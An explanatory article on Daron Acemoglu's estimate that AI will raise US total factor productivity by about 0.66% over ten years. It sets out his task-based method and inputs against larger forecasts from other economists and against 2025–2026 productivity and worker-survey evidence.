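# Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by about 0.7% in ten years

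## What did Acemoglu estimate, and how did he reach 0.66%?

Daron Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a 2024 Nobel laureate. Acemoglu (2024) estimated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that artificial intelligence would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it rises when the same workers and machines produce more. The 0.66% is the total gain relative to an economy without recent AI, and spread evenly over the decade it adds less than 0.07 percentage points to growth each year.

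Acemoglu estimated 0.71% in his first draft, from April 2024. He lowered the estimate to 0.66% in his May 2024 working paper and kept that figure in the final article, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025. Many accounts give the estimate as 0.7%.

### The forecasts he was answering

Much bigger numbers were in circulation at the time. Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* (2023) put the gain at almost $7 trillion of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year), along with 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth. According to Bloomberg News' *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*, the 1.5 points are per year, for a decade, in a country where productivity had grown by only 1.3% a year in the decade to 2022. Ten years of that would leave US labour productivity about 16% higher. (The bank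 did not expect all of this soon: Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* has AI adding 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034.)

Acemoglu also disputes forecasts by the consultancy McKinsey, which he cites as a boost of $17.1 to $25.6 trillion from generative AI, and 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points of extra annual growth in advanced economies from AI and other automation together. This makes the gap between his estimates and McKinsey's look larger than it is. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) attributes only $6.1 to $7.9 trillion a year to generative AI, and reaches the larger total by adding $11.0 to $17.7 trillion for other kinds of AI and analytics. For generative AI alone, McKinsey estimates labour productivity growth of 0.1 to 0.6% a year through 2040. The bottom of that range is close to what Acemoglu's GDP figures imply, although his are for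 the US only and he means them to cover all recent AI, including computer vision.

### From tasks to the whole economy

Acemoglu treats the economy as a long list of tasks. A task is a unit of work within a job, which people, machines or both can do: writing a press release is a task, and a press officer's job contains many. Firms give each task to labour or to capital (which includes software), whichever does it more cheaply. AI can then raise productivity through four channels:

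- Automation, where AI takes over a task that people used to do, such as simple translation.
- Help to workers in tasks they keep. A programmer might let AI write the standard subroutines and get better at the rest of the program.
- Better automation of tasks that machines already do, for example in IT security.
- New tasks, meaning work or products that did not exist before.

He counts the gains from AI automating tasks and helping workers. He leaves out improvements to tasks that are already automated, because generative AI mostly reaches different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He also leaves out new tasks, which is a bigger omission because he accepts that they could in principle be worth more than all the savings on existing work. He omits them because they are hard to measure, the AI industry is putting its effort elsewhere, and good ones may need new institutions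 and policies. Some new tasks could also do harm. In a rough calculation based on an experiment with Instagram and TikTok users, he finds that social media, digital advertising and the contest between hackers and IT security could add 2% to GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72%. He also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of science.

To add up the savings he uses Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose an economy spends $100 producing its output, and $5 of this goes on writing letters. If AI cuts the cost of letters by a fifth, the same output costs $99, so productivity has risen by about 1%. That is the letters' share of the economy (5%) times the cost saving (20%). The theorem extends this to every task at once:

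$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_{z} (\text{GDP share of task } z) \times (\text{cost saving in task } z)$$

When AI makes letters cheaper, prices change and workers move to other tasks, but in a competitive economy these changes add almost nothing to the direct savings at first. An extra hour of labour was already worth the same in every task, because otherwise some firm would have profited by hiring workers away from tasks where their time was worth less. Shifting an hour from letters to accounts therefore loses about as much as it gains.

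This is also why the theorem needs its two conditions. If a monopolist is holding output down, an extra hour of work is worth more in that firm than elsewhere, so moving workers in or out changes total output directly. If the savings are large, the shares shift as the savings accumulate. Acemoglu assumes tasks are complements (with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), so the economy spends a smaller share of its income on a task as it gets cheaper, and further savings there count for less. Because his inputs are small, allowing for this only lowers his estimate from 0.66% to about 0.64%. The correction would matter more if AI transformed a third of the economy.

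### The four inputs

Under the theorem, the estimate comes down to a product of four numbers:

$$\text{exposed share} \times \text{profitable share} \times \text{labour cost saving} \times \text{labour share}$$

Exposed tasks are those that AI could in principle do or speed up substantially, whether or not using it is profitable. Acemoglu takes them from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers had human annotators and the language model GPT-4 judge whether access to such a model would reduce the time needed for each of 19,265 tasks described in O\*NET, a US database of occupations. They found that about 15% of all tasks could be done significantly faster at the same quality with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56% with software built on top of the models.

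Acemoglu's figure is far lower, at 20%. He uses a finer index from the same project, in which GPT-4 graded how much of each task AI could do (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), and he counts every grade of 50% or less as zero. He then groups tasks into occupations, weights the occupations by their total wages, and treats the resulting share of wages as a share of GDP. The cutoff is a judgment call, and a strict one, but Eloundou and colleagues measured technical potential and did not predict when anyone would use it.

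The profitable share is the fraction of exposed tasks in which using AI costs less than it saves within the period. Acemoglu uses 23%, from *Beyond AI exposure* (Svanberg and colleagues, 2024). This is probably the weakest of the four inputs. *Beyond AI exposure* covers only computer vision, which is software that interprets images, but Acemoglu applies its result to writing, programming and all the other exposed tasks. There is no obvious reason why the economics of installing a vision system in a workplace should resemble those of giving an office worker a chatbot. Acemoglu himself says that the step is "not an innocuous" one, and that he had no other source. The figure also has a large effect on his estimate, because it removes more than three quarters of the exposed tasks. If using AI were profitable in all of them, the same formula would give 2.9%.

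For the labour cost saving, which counts wages only, he averages two experiments:

- Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited people from a range of white-collar occupations online and gave them writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases and short reports. One group could use ChatGPT, in its 3.5 version, and the other could not. The group with ChatGPT finished 40% faster, and graders scored its work 18% higher.
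- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a real customer service business that gave some of its staff an AI tool suggesting replies, which they could copy and paste. These staff resolved customers' problems about 14% faster on average, with no statistically significant change in quality. The best fifth of the staff gained nothing.

The mean is 27%. Acemoglu ignores the quality effects and assumes that reducing the time a task takes reduces its cost by the same proportion. The narrow evidence is probably a bigger worry, because he uses results from two kinds of text work, done with tools from 2023 or earlier, to represent every exposed task in the economy over ten years.

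The averaging also contains an error, though it has little effect on the final estimate. On the usual reading of the two experiments, the 40% is a fall in the time per task, while the 14% is a rise in the number of problems solved per hour. Someone who needs 40% less time gets 67% more done in an hour. Natural logarithms, which Hulten's theorem also uses, put both results on one scale. The two gains become 0.51 and 0.13, with a mean of 0.32, which raises the final estimate from 0.66% to about 0.79%. Converting both into time saved instead gives 40% and 12%, and a final estimate of 0.64%.

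The last input is the labour share, the part of the value produced that goes to workers. A firm that saves 27% of the wages in a task saves less than 27% of the total cost, because it still pays for the building and equipment. Acemoglu computes a labour share of 0.535 for the industries where exposed tasks occur, slightly below the 0.576 for the whole economy. The overall cost saving is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%. The labour share has the firmest basis of his four numbers because it comes from national accounts, although he assumes that AI saves nothing on capital.

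Multiplying the share of tasks exposed to AI by the fraction of those that are profitable to do with AI gives 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of GDP, which is the source of the common statement that AI will affect "about 5%" of tasks. Multiplying this by the average cost saving of 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.

### Variants, and the hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu also tries a few other values. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked freelance programmers to build a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster. He leaves this result out of the baseline because the task was unusually well defined and the assistant had trained on a lot of similar code. Including it raises the average labour cost saving to 36% and his productivity estimate to 0.89%. If instead the cost of computer vision falls by 10% a year, the profitable share rises from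 23% to 30% and the estimate to about 0.9%. Combining the two changes, which he doesn't do, gives only about 1.2%.

His preferred adjustment goes the other way. The experiments, he argues, all looked at easy-to-learn tasks, which have a reliable measure of success and a simple route from action to result. His example is boiling an egg. Hard-to-learn tasks lack these features. A doctor trying to find the cause of a persistent cough has to weigh many interacting details of the patient's history, and no large, clean record exists of which past diagnoses were right. An AI system can still learn from what doctors do, but without a measure of success nobody can easily pick out the best doctors for it to imitate. Acemoglu therefore expects it to end up near the average doctor, which leaves little room for savings. (The distinction is about learning from outside observation, and is not the same as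 difficulty for humans. Some programming is easy-to-learn in this sense.)

Acemoglu used hand labels and machine learning to sort the 4,089 exposed tasks into easy and hard. His research assistant, Can Yeşildere, classified the main verbs in the task descriptions as easy ("compute", "transcribe") or hard ("diagnose", "hire"), and did the same for 332 broader categories of work activity. An algorithm grouped the descriptions by the words they share. Yeşildere also labelled a random sample of 500 tasks by hand, and a model learned to predict those labels from the verbs, the categories and the word groups. The model gives "maintaining equipment service records" a 98% chance of being easy. It gives writing academic papers on climate research a 67% chance, which Acemoglu thinks is too high.

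By this method, 73% of exposed tasks, weighted by wages, are easy-to-learn and 27% are hard-to-learn. He keeps the 27% labour cost saving for the easy tasks and assumes 7% for the hard ones. The 7% is a guess, because no study had measured savings in hard-to-learn tasks. He took half of the customer service result because he thought these tasks must be harder for AI than answering customers. This lowers the estimate to 0.53%, which he considers more reasonable. Changing the guess does not change the estimate much. It would be 0.48% if AI saved nothing in hard-to-learn tasks, and the original 0.66% if it saved as much as in easy ones.

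### From TFP to GDP

GDP should grow by more than TFP, because firms invest more when production becomes more efficient. The link is

$$\Delta \ln \text{GDP} = \Delta \ln \text{TFP} + (\text{capital share}) \times \Delta \ln \text{capital}$$

As a benchmark, Acemoglu lets the stock of capital grow in line with output. With a capital share of 0.43, this amounts to dividing the TFP gain by 0.57, so 0.53% becomes 0.93% and 0.66% becomes 1.16%, again over the whole decade. If AI sets off the kind of investment that followed earlier waves of automation, his fuller model gives 1.4% to 1.56%. He adds that the extra GDP in this second case doesn't make people better off, because the money for the additional machines comes out of consumption. (Readers may also meet figures of 1.1% and 1.8%, for example from Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, an article from MIT's business school. They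 come from the April 2024 draft.)

### Is 0.66% an upper bound?

Acemoglu calls his estimate an upper bound, and hard-to-learn tasks are only part of the reason. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI at all in 2019, and many of the exposed tasks are in small and medium-sized firms, which he doesn't expect to change quickly. Firms also have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and this costs money. Greenwood and Yorukoglu, whom he cites, predicted at least 20 years of flat productivity for digital technologies before the gains arrived. He doesn't quantify the effects of slow adoption or reorganisation, but both would lower the estimate.

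Calling 0.66% a ceiling still claims too much, because two of his own variants reach about 0.9%. His reasons for expecting less also apply only to the channels he counts, so they don't limit what new tasks might add. A fairer description would be a central estimate of the productivity gain from cost savings on existing work, based on the experiments and cost studies of 2023 and early 2024. There are several reasons to lower it somewhat, and at least one large omission could raise it.

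Acemoglu writes that the share of tasks and the savings can't be estimated accurately, and that readers should treat his numbers, like everyone else's, as "suggestive". He multiplies four inputs, so an error in any of them changes the result in proportion. Doubling only the profitable share, to 46%, would double the estimate to about 1.3%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other values into the same formula and get a much larger gain.

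## Why do other economists get much larger numbers from similar methods?

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimate a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. They use Acemoglu's formula, with 60% of tasks exposed, AI profitable in 50% of those, a cost saving of 40% and a labour share of 57%:

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.57 = 0.068$$

This is about ten times Acemoglu's result. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a comparison by a research centre at his own university, their inputs exceed his by factors of 3.0 for exposure, 2.2 for profitability, 1.5 for the cost saving and 1.07 for the labour share. Exposure and profitability do most of the work. Changing only those two takes Acemoglu's 0.66% to 4.3%, while changing only the cost saving and the labour share takes it to 1.0%. (The centre also offers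 a calculator, where readers can try values of their own.)

The 60% is the hardest of these inputs to accept. Aghion and Bunel found estimates between 18.5% and 68%, and took the 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who judged exposure by the abilities that work requires rather than task by task. That study gives no share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel assume it is about the same as the share of tasks. Their broader measure probably also includes work that AI helps with less, yet they combine it with savings measured in experiments on tasks that suit AI well.

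They have a better case on profitability. Acemoglu's 23% reflects costs at the time, which are much more likely to fall over ten years than to stay the same. Aghion and Bunel assume they fall by 22% a year, the rate at which computing had been getting cheaper, which raises the share to about 50% after a decade. (If costs halved every year, it would be about 80%.) Computing is only part of the cost of installing an AI system, so 22% may be too fast. Changing only this share to 50% would raise Acemoglu's estimate to about 1.4%.

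They estimate the cost saving by averaging three experiments, including the programming study that Acemoglu left out. They also put the customer service gain at 25% instead of 14%, because the gain grew over the first few months. They use a labour share of 57% and attribute it to Acemoglu, although he used 53.5%.

When Aghion and Bunel use the lowest value they consider plausible for every input, they find that AI adds 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which matches Acemoglu's estimate. With the highest values, they get 1.24 points. They call 0.68 the median, but it is the result of using their preferred inputs.

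Aghion and Bunel also make a separate estimate from past technological revolutions. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s, as electricity spread through factories. In the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% with the spread of computers and the internet after 1995. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. This gives a sense of scale, but it assumes that AI is comparable to electricity and computers, which is the point in dispute. It also uses labour productivity, which usually grows faster than TFP.

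### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, apply much the same arithmetic to the years up to 2030. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, the research institute of the company that makes the AI model Claude and has a commercial interest in how people see AI's prospects. The authors say that the views are their own and that Claude helped with the research and writing. They don't assign probabilities to their three scenarios.

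They replace the profitable share with the share of cases in which people actually use AI for an affected task. They state cost savings in natural logarithms, so a saving of 0.30 means costs fall by 26%.

| | Exposed or affected | Profitable or adopted | Cost saving | Labour share | TFP gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years | 0.07 |
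| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% (0.30 in logs) | 60% | 0.7% in six years | 0.12 |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% (0.45) | 60% | 3.1% in six years | 0.51 |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% (0.80) | 60% | 13.4% in six years | 2.10 |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's in its inputs and its total, but the gain arrives in six years instead of ten. Three assumptions together make the extreme gain about twenty times the modest one: AI affects 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it three times as often, and each use saves 2.7 times as much in logs. Compared with a world without AI, GDP ends up 1.6% higher in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the middle one and 32% higher in the extreme one.

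All three scenarios start from nearly the same estimates for mid-2026. The authors estimate that AI then affected 14% of the economy's tasks, that people used it in about 10% of cases, and that it saved 0.30 to 0.45 each time. These figures imply that AI had already raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4%. This starting point is rough, because the 14% comes from data on how people use Claude and the 10% is a judgment based on a Census Bureau survey of firms. But most of the spread between 0.7% and 13.4% comes from what the authors assume about the following three and a half years.

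### An experiment and 100,000 conversations

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years while keeping two of Acemoglu's inputs. Merali, an economist at Yale, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online platform, and gave them tasks from their own professions, such as evaluating vendor contracts. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models of different sizes and ages. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders scored it at least 5 out of 7.

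People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, which means they worked about that much faster, and their grades were higher by a third of a standard deviation. Newer models also helped more. Each year of progress cut the time per task by a further 8%, and Merali extends this trend five years ahead:

$$\frac{1.813}{0.92^5} - 1 = 1.75$$

He uses this 175% gain in place of Acemoglu's 27%. He keeps the exposed share at 19.9% and sets the labour share at 57%, and multiplying the three gives 19.9%. He leaves out the profitable share because he assumes that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. Restoring it at 23% would reduce the result to 4.6%.

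Another problem is that the 175% is a rise in output per hour, while the formula needs a fall in costs, which cannot exceed 100%. In logarithms the gain is 1.01, which gives about 11%. But Merali also applies the fifth year's gain to the whole decade, and using the tenth year's would bring the result back up to 16%. The trend comes from short tasks and models released over about three years, so extending it to 2035 is speculative.

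In November 2025 Anthropic published an estimate based on 100,000 real conversations with Claude. Claude judged how long each task took and how long a professional would have needed without AI. The average time saving was 80%. Anthropic weighted the savings by the wages and working time that go into each task, assumed no saving on tasks absent from the sample, and estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. That corresponds to about 1.1 points of TFP growth a year, or 11% over a decade.

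The calculation assumes that the whole US economy adopts AI within ten years and that AI doesn't improve in that time. The 80% is probably too high, because it can't include the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work afterwards, and because people tend to use Claude for tasks it does well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic later halved the estimate after accounting for the tasks Claude fails at. The halved estimate is still several times larger than Acemoglu's.

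### The missing channels

All of these estimates add up savings on existing work. Acemoglu's critics object that he leaves out faster science, new tasks, and improvements to tasks that machines already do.

AI's effect on science could matter most in the long run. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, and with the dynamo and the microscope, whose effects lasted longer because they led to further inventions. Acemoglu considered large scientific effects unlikely within ten years. Korinek and colleagues lend him some support. Even in their extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because extra research takes decades to have its full effect.

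This result follows partly from how Korinek and colleagues built their model. Research receives a fixed share of GDP, so AI speeds it up only by making the economy bigger, and researchers' discoveries don't improve AI. They say their figure is probably a lower bound. Acemoglu's reply still seems reasonable for a forecast that ends in 2034, because a new material or drug has to pass physical tests before anyone can sell it. But the reply is less safe than when he wrote it, given AI's scientific results since then.

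His case for leaving out new tasks is weaker. If the AI industry puts little effort into them, we should expect few, but a few good ones could still be worth a lot. Some of them do harm, which is a reason to care less about GDP, but harmful products still count towards it. He roughly estimates that the harmful ones would raise GDP by 2%, about twice what he gets from all the savings on existing work. A forecast of measured output would have to include that increase, though a forecast of welfare would have to subtract something. His critics have no good number for new tasks either. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, new tasks give people work but add nothing directly to output.

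The historical evidence is mixed on whether Acemoglu was right to leave out better automation, meaning improvements to machines in tasks they already do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much US productivity would have grown if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. In private business, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. This supports Acemoglu's omission, because it implies that improving machines in their existing tasks added fairly little by itself.

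But Jones and Tonetti also find that most of the gain from automating a task comes after the switch. Firms switch when the machine and the worker cost about the same, so they save almost nothing at first. The machine's productivity then grows at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the worker's. A single saving of 27%, fixed for the decade, misses this. (The numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in which year, a step they themselves call "heroic".)

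### Does the estimate freeze AI at its 2023 ability?

Acemoglu's estimate largely leaves out future improvements in AI. The savings he uses come from tools of 2023 or earlier, and he allows for progress mainly in a variant where computer vision gets 10% cheaper each year. Merali's finding that each year of model progress cuts task time by 8% is direct evidence that better models save more time.

Acemoglu would answer that in hard-to-learn tasks, even a more powerful system can only copy average human practice. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes this as a wall between easy and hard tasks, and contrasts it with Korinek's view that difficulty is a continuous scale that AI keeps climbing. The same article mentions that AI passes medical licensing and bar exams. These results are weaker evidence against the wall than they seem, because exam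 questions have recorded correct answers, which are often unavailable for a task like diagnosing a persistent cough.

Merali's experiment also gives a reason to expect less from better models. On analytical tasks, the strongest models scored above 6 out of 7 working alone. People using AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, so those with the strongest models made the models' work worse. On tasks that took several steps and outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI brought no statistically significant gain in earnings. But participants had only a basic chatbot, so this result is weak evidence about the AI agents of late 2026.

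Acemoglu's assumption that AI's ability stays fixed explains at most part of his low estimate. Anthropic also held ability fixed, at its 2025 level, and got 11%. The rest of the difference comes from Anthropic's larger savings per task and its assumption that everyone adopts AI.

### When the savings are large

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. When tasks are complements it overstates large savings, because it ignores the shrinking share of a task that gets cheaper. When all tasks start with equal costs and one group of them gets cheaper, the full gain is

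$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} = -\frac{1}{1-\sigma}\,\ln\!\left[1 - s\left(1 - e^{-(1-\sigma)a}\right)\right]$$

where *s* is the group's initial share of the economy, *a* is the fall in its costs in logarithms, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is below one for complements. For small savings this is almost the same as *s* × *a*, the theorem's answer.

Suppose again that letters take up 5% of the economy, and that AI makes them ten times cheaper. Their price falls by 2.3 in logarithms, so the theorem gives a gain of 5% × 2.3, or 11.5%. With Acemoglu's σ of 0.5, the true gain is 7.0%. Even free letters would add only about 10%, because everything else would still cost what it did before.

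*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that this matters in practice. Sectors with slow productivity growth came to take up a larger share of US spending, and Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this and similar effects reduced total TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. The theorem also understates damage, because allowing for nonlinear effects nearly tripled their estimate of how much the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output.

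The objection therefore changes Acemoglu's estimate little, because his inputs are small, and changes the estimates of those who disagree with him more. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, multiplying the inputs gives 3.2%, while the exact gain from cheaper tasks is 2.9%. Merali's result, already down to 11% in logarithms, falls to about 9%.

### Great capability, limited growth

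Some economists expect AI to become extremely capable but still doubt that growth will explode. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) extends the reasoning about letters to the whole economy. If every task is essential, the tasks that improve slowest are "weak links" that limit total output. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates strongly only once machines do the vast majority of the tasks.

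Jones and Tonetti quantify this with a model in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas produce more automation. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of US business. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

The main disagreement is over how soon machines will take over the last human tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti don't consider scenarios in which automation comes early enough. In their fastest case, growth is 13% in 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%. Weak links don't rule this out in theory. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation advances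 fast enough. History is some guide to how fast it will advance, but there has been no past period in which machines could do most office work.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think several conditions would have to hold at once. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap instead of shifting to personal services or scarce land. Firms would need buyers for all the extra output and a reason to invest in producing it. AI would also have to automate research and set off explosive technological progress, without causing cyber incidents that destroy much of the value. Moll and Imas have bet money that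 US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, which is a much safer bet than one with a 10% threshold.

They suggest growth of 4 to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, while stressing that it isn't a forecast. At 4.7%, the economy doubles in 15 years. The US economy grows by about 2% a year, so their baseline implies 2 to 3 extra percentage points annually, compared with about 0.1 in Acemoglu's GDP figures.

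Economists as a group expect less than Moll and Imas. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, they gave a 47% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to, for example, complete five-day coding tasks and run semi-autonomous laboratories. They gave a further 14% chance that it would outperform all software engineers and run companies as well as a competent chief executive. Yet they forecast growth near the historical trend, at about 2.5% a year to 2050. This is total growth, including drags such as an ageing population, so it doesn't isolate what they expect from AI. Many pointed to slow adoption and the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity.

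Even in the scenario with the most capable AI, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5% a year, less than Moll and Imas treat as a baseline. The economists were far from certain, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 in that scenario runs from 1% to 7%.

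## What has happened since 2024, and has Acemoglu changed his estimate?

Acemoglu has kept his estimate, although he says that AI models have improved much faster than he expected. Official productivity statistics can't yet show whether he was right. Surveys of how people use AI at work are more informative, and taken at face value, they imply that AI has already raised productivity by more than he forecast for the whole decade.

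### Productivity statistics

US labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by 2.16% a year from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to mid-2025, compared with 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). But growth in 2025 was about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average of 2%, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

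AI is probably not the main cause of the pickup. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve Board economists (2026) conclude that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth have been small so far, and that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They think large and lasting effects are likely later. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that a few industries account for most of the gains. Industries that use more AI grew faster, but this explains little of the overall change. Syverson (2026) also finds a bigger pickup in sectors with more AI, but the relationship may be due to chance.

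None of this counts for or against Acemoglu, because his estimate is too small for these statistics to detect. It amounts to 0.066 percentage points a year, and the difference between the growth rates of 2.16% and 1.43% is eleven times that. Suppose productivity growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point from year to year, for reasons unrelated to AI. To tell an extra δ points a year apart from zero, at the usual two standard errors, economists would need about

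$$n = \left(\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^2$$

years of data. For Acemoglu's 0.066 points, that is about 900 years. For the 0.68 points of Aghion and Bunel it is about nine, and even this assumes that economists know how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

A large, broad acceleration in productivity growth by the early 2030s could therefore show that Acemoglu's estimate was too low. Slow growth couldn't confirm his estimate, because growth would also be slow if AI had added nothing.

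### Hours saved at work

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly survey of American workers, and the results appear in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. In August 2026, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Across all workers, including those who never use AI, time spent using it made up 5.3% of work hours, and the time it saved equaled 2.1% of work hours.

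These figures are down from May, when they were 45.2% of workers, 6.3% of hours and a saving of 2.2% (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). The fall could be seasonal, since the quarterly series in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) also dips slightly in the summer of 2025. The saving grew from 1.4% of hours in late 2024 to 2.0% a year later, but it has hardly changed during 2026.

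The survey results can be put into Acemoglu's formula. For every 100 hours people work, they use AI in 5.3, and without it the same work would have taken another 2.1 hours. AI therefore cuts 7.4 hours of work to 5.3, a saving of 28%. Those 7.4 hours are 7.2% of the 102.1 hours that all the work would have taken without AI. Multiplying the 28% by the 7.2% and by Acemoglu's labour share gives the gain in TFP.

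| | Acemoglu's forecast for ten years | Implied by the August 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| Labour saved in that work | 27% | 28% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 53.5% (his figure) |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 1.1% |

Acemoglu's 27% figure has held up surprisingly well, considering that he took it from two experiments with early tools. But the survey suggests that people already use AI for more of their work than he expected them to after ten years.

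The gain could also be larger than 1.1%. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reports a calculation from late 2024 that applied a standard model of production to the survey's data on hours, wages and time savings. It found that saving 1.4% of hours raises productivity by 1.1%. In proportion, saving 2.1% of hours would raise it by about 1.6%. The productivity gain relative to hours saved is higher than the labour share alone would give, probably because better-paid workers save more time.

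Some of the gain came before Acemoglu published his estimate, so arguably that part shouldn't count towards his ten-year total. But the increase since late 2024 alone, 0.7% of hours, implies a TFP gain of about 0.4%. That would be more than half of his total in under two years.

All of this assumes that saved time becomes output. The St. Louis Fed economists warn that workers may keep the time for themselves if their employers don't know about it, which would make them better off without raising productivity. If workers kept 40% of the saved time, the 1.1% would fall to Acemoglu's 0.66%. The survey also leaves out what employers pay for AI and any time colleagues spend correcting AI's mistakes.

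It also assumes that people can judge how much time they save. Respondents have to estimate how many more hours they would have needed last week without AI, which is hard to know. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that participants in experiments often get instructions and training, while ordinary workers may not know how to use the tools well. We should therefore expect smaller savings in real jobs than in experiments, but the survey finds about the same savings. Respondents may be exaggerating, or the savings may be similar because people at work can choose the tasks where AI helps them most.

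A second survey gives a similar total. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, report that 33% of workers use AI at least monthly and save an hour or more a week, including 9% who save at least eight hours. This implies an average of at least 0.96 hours per worker, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week. The 9% account for more than half of all the hours saved, so the result depends heavily on whether a small group is reporting accurately. (In the quarterly survey the top answer is four hours or more, which limits this problem but could understate the largest savings.)

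Korinek and colleagues estimated a much smaller gain for mid-2026, of 0.25 to 0.4%. Most of the difference comes from their lower estimate of AI use. Their inputs, based partly on a survey of firms, imply that people used AI for only 1.4% of the economy's work. Firms may not know about much of their staff's chatbot use, and staff may overstate it, so actual use is probably somewhere in between. AI may plausibly have already passed Acemoglu's 0.66%, but this is far from certain.

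The task-level data suggest that AI use could still grow a lot. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share of workers using AI is at least a fifth for more than 40% of job tasks, but at least half for fewer than 3%. The 40% figure makes Acemoglu's exposed share of 20% look low, although using AI for a task doesn't prove that it saves much time. In a working paper with the same title, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in who uses AI for what.

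### Better models

Acemoglu's 27% figure is based on tools from 2023 or earlier, which were clearly much weaker than those in use now. Carollo and colleagues cite the research organisation METR's finding that new models can complete increasingly long software development tasks, and an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. However, progress in software is weak evidence about work in the rest of the economy.

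It is less clear that better models have made each hour of AI use more valuable. In August 2026, people saved about 0.4 hours for every hour they spent using AI. The ratio was about the same in late 2024, taking the midpoint of a wide range for hours of use. This supports Acemoglu's view that more capable models don't automatically produce savings. But the comparison is rough, and newer users may do work that suits AI less well.

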